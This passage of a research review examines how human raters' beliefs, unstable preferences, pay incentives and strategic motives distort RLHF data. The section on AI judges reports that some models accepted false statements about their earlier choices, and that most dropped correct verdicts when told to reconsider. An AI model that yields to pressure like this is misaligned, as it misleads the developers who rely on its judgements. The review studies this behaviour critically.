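Regret measures a decision against the best possible future, but the system in training may be far from perfect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver. A rater who prefers it for that reason may be training a clumsy driver to take a road it could drive off.

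Their model therefore replaces the best possible behaviour with the behaviour the rater expects from the system after training. In a simplified setting, they prove that if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ at 0.9, misjudging an action by 1 point could reduce total reward by up to 10 points.

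In a simulated grid with two cliffs, the system sometimes moved at random, and the simulated raters assumed how often this happened. At three of the four levels of randomness tested, the system did best when the raters assumed the correct level. When half the moves were random, for example, the average score was −7.4 if raters knew this and −8.5 if they assumed the system never moved at random. The exception was a system that moved at random 10% of the time, which scored 3.1 when raters assumed it never did and 1.5 when their beliefs were accurate. Accurate beliefs are therefore a sensible default, but they don't always give the best results.

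Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real choices by asking people to compare clips of fast and cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, one watched it crash and one watched no video, with 46 people in each group after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving, a small but statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. The study shows that a vivid demonstration can shift choices, but it gives less evidence about how much raters' ordinary beliefs matter.

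Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations and periodically showing them its latest behaviour during training. This seems worthwhile even if the effect is small, because it takes little effort and doesn't require estimating a bias.

### Prospect theory in the training loss

Other researchers have built an existing psychological theory into the training method. According to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In their experiments with money gambles, a typical person valued a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 × z^0.88. If we ignore the theory's account of how people distort probabilities, such a person would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least about $250.

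*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this curve into a loss for language models. Raters mark single replies as good or bad rather than comparing pairs. The "outcome" is how much more likely the model is to write a reply than it was before training, and the reference point is the average of that quantity over the replies the model might write. Training pushes good replies above the reference point and bad ones below it, with less force the further they have already moved.

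KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer good examples. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, describes KTO as a way to train without paired data.

These results are weak evidence about raters' mistakes, because a loss function can train a good model without describing anyone's psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with a logistic one to make training stable. They also replaced the figure of 2.25 with two adjustable weights, which developers can use to compensate for having many more bad examples than good ones.

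The same doubt applies to KTO's successor, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which added the missing part of prospect theory, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues had to assume that this distortion has the same shape for text as for money, because measuring it over all possible replies is infeasible. With this change, training on suitable stored replies worked as well as the slower method of generating fresh ones throughout. But a version of it also made training more efficient on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and, as they acknowledge, human utility seems irrelevant. At least some of the benefit probably comes from better optimisation.

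### Lowering β for suspect choices

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses raters' mistakes. It gives each choice its own β, whereas Ghosal and colleagues had estimated one β for each kind of feedback.

First, another language model acts as a detector. It reads the question, both replies and the rater's choice, and estimates the chance D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then converts D into β:

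β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the threshold at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05. The reward model then trains on the usual loss with that β inside it:

loss = log(1 + e^(−β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

When two replies have equal scores, each choice pushes the chosen reply's score above the other's with a force of β/2. Suppose three raters make the biased choice and one doesn't. With β = 1 for everyone, the biased choices exert a total force of 1.5, against 0.5 for the unbiased one. With the new values, the totals are 0.07 and 0.48, so the reply chosen by the minority gets the higher score.

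Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping. A typical example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a former student activist and often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible.

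They reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one biased, and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a language model. The table shows the share of test questions the language model answered correctly.

| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
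| Trained with β = 1 | 1.8% | about 10% |
| Trained with a separate β for each choice | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The gain on CogBias is large, and the method also helped when votes for the biased answer outnumbered votes for the correct one five to one. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions, didn't change significantly. The BRU result is much weaker because its test set had only 21 questions and 49.2% is about what a coin toss would give.

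Horter and colleagues also tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and random ones, and these did no better than β = 1. This is unsurprising, because a fixed β leaves the rankings unchanged and a random one is unrelated to bias. The comparison shows that the detector supplied useful information, but it doesn't show that adjusting β is the best way to use it, because the baselines did not include discarding the choices the detector flagged.

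### What the detector has to know

The method works only if the detector can already tell which answer is biased. In one test on BRU, Horter and colleagues removed the information about which answer was biased, leaving only an estimate of whether the question invited bias. Accuracy fell to 9.4%, about the same as with β = 1. On CogBias, the method gained more than 80 percentage points over β = 1 on each of the 21 biases that the detector recognised at least 85% of the time. It gained at most 1 point on the four biases where the detector performed close to chance. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the detector's scores were backwards, and reversed those scores.

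If the detector can identify the biased answer, it's not clear what the raters add. Every question in these experiments had exactly one correct and one biased answer, so finding the biased one also identified the correct one. A developer could have trained on the detector's output and ignored the simulated raters. Real replies differ in many ways at once, so human choices could contain information that the detector lacks. The method would be most valuable in that case, but simulated choices with a fixed ratio of biased to correct answers can't test it.

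Lowering β also differs from giving a choice less weight. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose the same reply, and the detector gives all 100 choices a D of 0.8 because it can't identify which reply the bias favours. If the developer multiplies each choice's loss by 0.05, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores stays at 1. If the developer sets β to 0.05 instead, the best-fitting gap rises to about 20, because a lower β requires a larger gap to fit the same choices. At first both methods reduce each choice's effect on the scores, so the difference emerges only as training goes on.

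Horter and colleagues largely avoided the stretching by their choice of settings. On CogBias they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.8 gets a β of about 0.000006 and has almost no effect however long training lasts. On BRU they used k = 100, which makes the cutoff even sharper. At these settings the formula comes close to deleting suspect choices, and a developer who wanted a gentler discount would be safer putting the weight outside the loss.

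The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people said they preferred. In their defence, they say they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, where probability theory settles the answer, but much less so for a rater who prefers two friendly sentences about ibuprofen to four careful paragraphs. A detector might score that choice as a bias towards easy reading, even if the rater made it because they think a worried person needs a short answer.

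## The case that many answers do not report a preference

A developer who corrects a rater's mistakes has to assume that the rater had a preference to be mistaken about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question that assumption and argue that developers should check whether an answer measures a preference at all before modeling its errors or combining it with other people's answers. They accept that raters usually have a preference when one reply is clearly better. Their doubts concern questions about values, such as whether a request is harmful or a political reply is neutral. Researchers have known since the 1960s that people readily answer such questions without a settled view.

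### Opinions that exist only in the interview

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a survey that asked the same American voters the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two times in a row. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so.

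Converse found that an answer from two years ago predicted today's answer no better than one from four years ago. If these voters had gradually changed their minds, the more recent answer should have been the better predictor. He proposed that some people hold a perfectly stable opinion and the rest answer at random. If 30% are stable and 70% toss a coin, 65% (13 in 20) will give the same answer both times. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on that question. An answer given without any underlying opinion is called a non-attitude.

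However, the noisily rational model can produce the same figures. Suppose every voter leans one way and gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time. Then 65% of voters will give matching answers in any two interviews, and old answers will predict later ones as well as recent answers do. Both accounts also imply that just under half of voters will give the same answer in all three interviews.

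Converse also considered whether the questions were badly written. He found that people who had shown a strong interest in an issue elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it, so the question worked for people who cared. This is good evidence that interest makes answers stable, but it doesn't settle whether the other voters had weak opinions or none, since people who care about an issue may just lean more heavily to one side. The difference matters to a developer because collecting many votes will reveal which way people lean if their opinions are weak, but not if they have no opinions and answer at random.

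### Preferences that depend on how the question is asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of gambles. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. One pair offered

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
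- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both gambles are worth about $3.95 on average. If a student values them on a single scale, they should put the higher price on the gamble they choose. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer gamble. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so they weren't indifferent between the gambles.

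Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people name prices and make choices in different ways. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when they choose, so the size of the prize affects their answer less.

Asking the same question again doesn't expose this kind of conflict, because each method can give a stable answer that is incompatible with the other's. In a later version with real winnings, one student chose the safer gamble all three times, then priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of the interview that followed, the student says he is satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

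Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) recounts how economists tried to make preference reversals disappear. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 reasons why the effect might be irrelevant to economics, designed experiments around them, and still found reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated it in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This could mean that the markets uncovered people's true preferences, or that people learned to be consistent.

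Slovic concludes that in complex or unfamiliar decisions people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time. The noisily rational model instead assumes that raters already have a preference and sometimes misjudge it when they answer.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In an experiment Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive, a task called matching. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People choosing directly seem to favour whichever option is better on the most important quality, while matching makes them trade qualities off against each other. Similarly, raters who compare two chatbot replies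 directly might give accuracy more weight relative to kindness than raters who score each reply separately. Developers use both formats.

Defenders of pairwise comparison can cite *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017), in which people made the same choices repeatedly. Their choices varied but mostly fitted a consistent ranking, and values inferred from them showed few reversals. When the same people named prices directly, the usual reversals appeared. This suggests that answers to one type of question can be coherent enough for the choice formula, which is reassuring because RLHF relies mostly on choices. It doesn't show that the resulting scale would also fit answers to other types of question.

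### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to sort raters' answers into four kinds, each with its own test and remedy.

| Kind of answer | What the rater did | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered without a preference because the task required an answer | Ask again later and look for large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
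| Constructed preference | Put a preference together from whatever stood out | Reword the question and see whether the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Misread the task, skimmed or reacted to the layout | Change the order, and look for illogical scores such as a high mark for a broken reply | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reported a real view, perhaps one not yet settled | Check that the answer survives changes of time, wording and order, and fits related answers | Train on it |

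These tests overlap, because a rater whose score changes on a second viewing may have had no preference or may have constructed a different one each time. Ghafouri and colleagues tell the two apart by the content being rated. They think a reply about a controversial celebrity gives people something to have a preference about, but a greeting does not. Their classification therefore depends partly on their own view of what people can care about.

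Consistency tests also miss raters who understand the question differently. If one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass every test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to catch this.

The choice formula can represent a non-attitude if β is set to zero for that rater and topic, but a developer can't tell from the votes alone when to do this, since a rater who finds the replies equally good produces the same even split. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models are available, but argue that the four kinds of answer need different remedies, not just extra parameters.

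A more practical reply is that unstable answers can still be useful. If a rater picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and at β = 1 the formula converts it into a gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such an answer can be defensible when the rater weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. They object that the formula treats two other cases the same way. A rater with no preference who answers four times has a 50% chance of splitting three to one by luck. Another rater might pick A only when its wording sounds more technical, as it does in 75% of contexts.

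More data would fix the problem of lucky guesses, because a guessing rater's answers will approach an even split. But a rater swayed by the wording will keep responding to something the model shouldn't learn, however much data is collected. Ghafouri and colleagues' answer is therefore much stronger for systematic variation than for non-attitudes.

### Repeated and reworded questions in two datasets

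To see how often this happens, Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets, counting a difference of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. One of them, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies. In 44 cases, the same person had given inconsistent scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt, with an average difference of 35 points. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

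The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers consider this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind.

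The researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. PRISM's raters were scoring turns within whole conversations, so "You're welcome!" could deserve a higher score after useful advice than after useless advice.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure is less reliable because they matched pairs by prompt. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in their main analysis, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. A rater who gives different scores to different answers to the same question may be rating them correctly. The number of pairs compared is also unclear, since the main analysis gives 683 and an appendix gives 43,933 for the same similarity threshold.

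In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for pairs that made the same request in different words, and found three. On these, 71% of raters' pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about executives' education, but in 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater scored one reactor request at 100 and the other request at 0.

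A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The reactor prompts are requests for much the same thing, but one includes ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which a layperson could take for ordinary engineering. That rater may have been firmly against nuclear accidents but not known enough to recognise a request to cause one. If so, an expert rater would be more useful than better rewording tests.

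### What filtering would remove

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential finding is that dropping inconsistent raters would change which prompts count as harmful. For this they used a different measure, which they call the inconsistency ratio. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect if they had picked the same number of that rater's scores at random:

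inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within a theme) / (expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores)

Raters with below-median inconsistency ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters with above-median ratios. Filtering out high-inconsistency raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If unstable answers were only random noise, the two groups should have had similar averages, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

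The 13-point gap is between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 7 points. Some of the flipped verdicts may also come from using fewer raters. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the raters at random.

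A bigger problem is that this ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. Suppose two raters score five privacy requests that range from trivial to serious. One gives all five a score of 90, and the other gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first rater gets a ratio of zero, the best possible. The second gets a ratio of about 1 if their scores vary as much on other topics, and Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet the second rater may have read more carefully, and may reasonably think that only some privacy requests are harmful.

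Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people with real but mixed views, and would make the resulting labels stricter. It wouldn't obviously exclude one social group, though, because raters' politics, demographics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering improves a reward model.

### Swapping raters' choices

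*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their answer. It adapted a method called choice blindness, in which people originally chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

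One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the answer they had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. A person can choose a reply for good reasons, forget the details, and trust what the page lists as their choice. Participants couldn't check, because the other reply was no longer on the screen. Some people also noticed the swap without objecting. Nine participants reported no swap at the time but described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

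The written justifications give a more mixed picture.

| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The reply the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The substituted reply | 21% |
| Neither, only vague praise | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Only 21% clearly defended the reply they had rejected. Wu used AI models to sort the justifications and checked the results by hand, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

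In normal RLHF nobody swaps the answers, and the rater's first click is used for training, so the experiment is more informative about raters' explanations than about the choices themselves. A developer who asks raters to justify their choices afterwards may get reasons the raters made up on the spot. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which a swapped face influenced people's later choices, which is more direct evidence that answering can create a preference.

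Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, barely better than chance. This may be because the pairs were close in quality, the participants were careless, or people have different tastes. Wu then corrupted training labels to test how many bad labels reward models could tolerate, but that experiment doesn't show how many real labels are arbitrary.

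### AI judges under the same test

If people's answers are unstable, developers could use AI models as judges instead. Wu tested 15 models from eight providers on 200 pairs of replies each. After a model had chosen a reply and explained why, Wu told it that it had chosen the other reply and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models did much better than the humans, but they had an easier task because their original answer was still in the text they were processing. When Wu had the models choose without explaining, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still almost never accepted it.

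The models did far worse under pressure. When Wu correctly stated which reply a model had chosen but said the other was much better and told the model to reconsider, the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time. (This median excludes two of the 15 models because of a coding error.) A model that can reliably report its earlier choice may therefore still abandon it when someone disagrees.

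This is a good reason not to let anyone with an interest in an AI judge's verdict communicate with it. This matters less when the judge scores each reply once and nobody argues with it. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

Even a perfectly stable AI judge wouldn't solve the problem if developers had selected it for agreeing with people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that high agreement with human answers is meaningless if those answers are non-attitudes.

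### Asking raters again

The most direct way to find out whether raters' choices are stable is to ask them the same question again later. AI researchers rarely do this. Wu leaves it to future work, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used RLHF datasets, the same person seldom rates the same reply twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of replies that used a chatbot's memory and said which they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 77%.

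If we treat each answer as a choice between two replies, the 68% has the same two explanations as Converse's surveys. We would expect it if everyone picked their preferred reply 80% of the time, or if raters had firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and guessed in the rest. Answers of "slightly better" were less stable than answers of "much better", as the noisily rational model predicts for smaller reward gaps. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" answers. This makes the test cleaner but may discard useful information, since dropping low-confidence choices generally didn't improve the reward model in the summarising project that Kaufmann and colleagues describe.

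Larger tests would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Such tests would identify raters who are guessing, but a strict cutoff would also exclude many others. Suppose a developer keeps only raters who give the same answer on at least 15 of 20 repeated comparisons. About 2% of pure guessers would pass, but about two thirds of raters who pick their preferred reply 80% of the time would fail, even though their votes contain plenty of information. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest two safer options, which are to give less consistent raters less weight and to offer everyone a "cannot judge" option.

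Stable personal preferences may also be unnecessary for some projects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022. They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When hiring raters, they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater in such a project can have no opinion about ibuprofen and still correctly apply a rule that favours thorough answers. Repeating the question then tests how reliably the rater applies the rule, and non-attitudes are a problem mainly where the instructions leave the answer open.

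## The case that raters act from several motives

A rater can have a clear preference and still not report it. People who compare replies are doing a job, and they may want to earn money, finish quickly, please a client, enjoy the work, feel fairly treated or influence the AI. The choice formula omits these motives because it assumes that answers are sincere. A rater paid by the item might pick the longer answer about ibuprofen after two seconds. This may be a sensible use of the rater's time, but the developer will record the choice as a judgement about medical advice.

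### Why people do the work

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey in which Claartje ter Hoeven asked more than 5,000 people why they do data work through online platforms. About 73% were "explorers", who had started recently and often do the work temporarily or occasionally. Some older explorers treat it as a pastime, like playing Candy Crush. Another 10% were "enthusiasts", who had also started recently but were more likely to have above-average household incomes. The remaining 16% were "supplementers" and "dependents", whose names suggest they need the money more.

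These figures count people rather than labels. Someone who works every day produces far more labels than someone who occasionally works for ten minutes, so the minority who need the money could supply most of the data. Recruitment can add to this effect. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers chose the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for an early RLHF project and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality.

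*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA (a union at Google's parent company) and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The survey respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 25% relied on public assistance. A union's survey may attract people with complaints. The voluntary survey in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, may instead have attracted satisfied annotators, and only 11 responded. All 11 called the task enjoyable and 73% thought the pay was fair, although 55% found the work repetitive.

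Developers increasingly hire professionals too. Mercor, a company that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT. She joined Mercor because she was running out of money and needed somewhere to live, but she also found the work interesting and said it felt like a real job.

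The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Her next job offer was to judge chatbot conversations, partly on whether the tone was right. It arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction. Shaken by losing the first job so suddenly, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

### Time limits, monitoring and AI help

Many data workers get an estimated time for each task. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who got these estimates felt that they were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A rater with too little time or training may have to skip some of the reading to keep up.

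Unpaid time adds to the pressure. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours a week would earn less than $12 an hour after counting eight unpaid hours of waiting. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) measured a similar loss by recording 100 Mechanical Turk workers as they completed 40,903 tasks. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour for paid work, but $2.83 after counting the time they spent finding tasks and managing payments.

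The form of payment matters as well as the amount. Raters paid by the item have an incentive to rush, while those paid by the hour have an incentive to stretch a task out if they may not get another. This gives companies a reason to monitor people who work at home. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer, and Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports that some Mercor contractors complained of intrusive surveillance. Such software may show that a rater is at the keyboard, but it can't show whether they are considering the replies carefully.

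Raters also have reasons to feel unfairly paid. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertised rates on 4 December 2026 for roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform offered $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta was ending, and some said the company then offered them similar work for less, according to Business Insider. These reports show that raters have grievances but don't measure whether aggrieved raters choose less carefully.

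Raters can save time by asking a chatbot to do the task. Both companies that supplied raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human choices, took measures to stop them from using language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33 to 46% of crowd workers on a task summarising medical abstracts had used one. That estimate is old and comes from a writing task, where the text can give clues that a model wrote it. Copied choices are harder to detect because a click doesn't show who made the decision.

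### Paying for careful work

A developer who pays raters but can't observe their effort has what economists call a principal-agent problem, with the developer as principal and the rater as agent. The usual solution is to check some of the work and make pay depend on the result.

Suppose careful reading costs a rater $0.30 of effort per item and raises the chance of a correct label from 50% to 90%. The developer audits a random share q of the items and pays a bonus b for each audited label that is correct. Care raises the expected bonus by 0.4 × q × b, so it is worthwhile for the rater only if

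0.4 × q × b > 0.30, or q × b > 0.75

With a 10% audit, the bonus must exceed $7.50. At exactly $7.50, a careful rater expects $0.675 in bonuses per item and has $0.375 left after the cost of effort. A rater who guesses also expects $0.375.

This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the correct answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the case where raters and auditors can legitimately disagree. Suppose a careful rater and an expert each pick the better reply 73% of the time, as the choice formula predicts for a gap of 1 at β = 1. They will agree on 61% of comparisons, while a guesser will agree with the expert on 50%. Being careful now raises a rater's chance of a bonus when audited by only 11 percentage points, so a 10% audit needs a bonus of about $28.

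Liu and colleagues used four real datasets to calculate how many comparisons an ideal expert would have to check to identify careless raters. On three of them, the expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 per rater. If a rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week and needs a weekly check, a company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

They propose showing raters some comparisons twice instead. In their model, a rater reads a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

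P(same answer) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ is the chance that even a careful rater effectively guesses the second time. With δ = 0.02, the value in their main simulations, a fully careful rater repeats 99% of their choices and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 89%.

But δ may be much larger. In the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all fully careful, δ was 0.64. At that δ, a rater who was careful 80% of the time would repeat 64% of their choices, and distinguishing them from a fully careful rater would take a great many repeats.

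The assumption that careless raters choose at random is a bigger problem. A rater can pass every repeat test by always picking the longer reply, without reading either one, or by copying a chatbot whose verdict on a given pair never changes. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage the shortcuts that do the most harm to a reward model, because they push every choice in the same direction.

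Liu and colleagues also compare a single bonus for passing a threshold score with pay that rises in proportion to the score. Both expose raters to bad luck, and a company has to compensate people who dislike risk. To halve its resulting loss, the company needs about twice as many checks with proportional pay, but three to four times as many with a single bonus. If raters didn't mind risk, a suitable proportional contract would remove the loss entirely, however few items the company checked, but a rater who is saving for a rental deposit, for example, probably does mind.

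### Paying raters to agree

A developer who can't afford experts could pay raters for matching one another. Suppose each match earns $2, careful reading again costs $0.30 and gives 90% accuracy, and the longer reply is better 60% of the time. The table shows what a rater expects to gain per item after subtracting the cost of effort.

| This rater | If the others read carefully | If the others pick the longer reply |
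|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | $1.34 | $0.86 |
| Picks the longer reply | $1.16 | $2.00 |

If everyone else is careful, this rater does best by being careful too. But once everyone picks the longer reply, nobody gains by reading, and each rater earns $0.66 more per item than when all of them were careful. Raters can settle on length without conspiring, because it is visible at a glance and is an obvious guess at what others will choose. The developer sees perfect agreement, although only 60% of the labels are right.

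Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a partial solution in 2013, which pays raters for agreeing on the same question but subtracts their agreement across different questions. Raters who always click the left-hand reply earn nothing, because their clicks match just as often across different questions. Picking the longer reply still earns money, since its position varies and raters' clicks therefore match less often across different questions than on the same one.

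Hidden test questions with known answers would help, but only if they include items where the shortcut fails. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, chose its test questions from items on which earlier labellers had agreed strongly. Such questions catch people who aren't paying attention, but they may miss people who take a shortcut that works on easy items. The study recruited only people with approval ratings of 95 to 100%. Where such ratings decide who gets work, raters have a reason to give the answer they think the client expects.

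### Raters who want to influence the model

Some raters may care how the trained model behaves, and they can gain from misreporting their preferences even if no money is at stake. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's values and then choose the behaviour with the highest total value.

One of their examples can be put in terms of thoroughness and warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both, and style B scores 0.75 on thoroughness and 0 on warmth. The first rater values only thoroughness and the second only warmth. If both are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the method chooses A. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like thoroughness, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true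 total falls from 1 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, but their proof gives that rater a lot of influence. With 11 raters, it corresponds to ten honest people who each report a preference of strength 1 and a liar who reports one of strength 10. Under the choice formula, raters can exaggerate like this by always picking the reply they favor, because someone with a preference of strength 1 picks the worse reply 27% of the time and someone with a preference of strength 10 almost never does. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices, so one rater in 11 would have much less influence, though they could still decide comparisons on which the others were evenly split.

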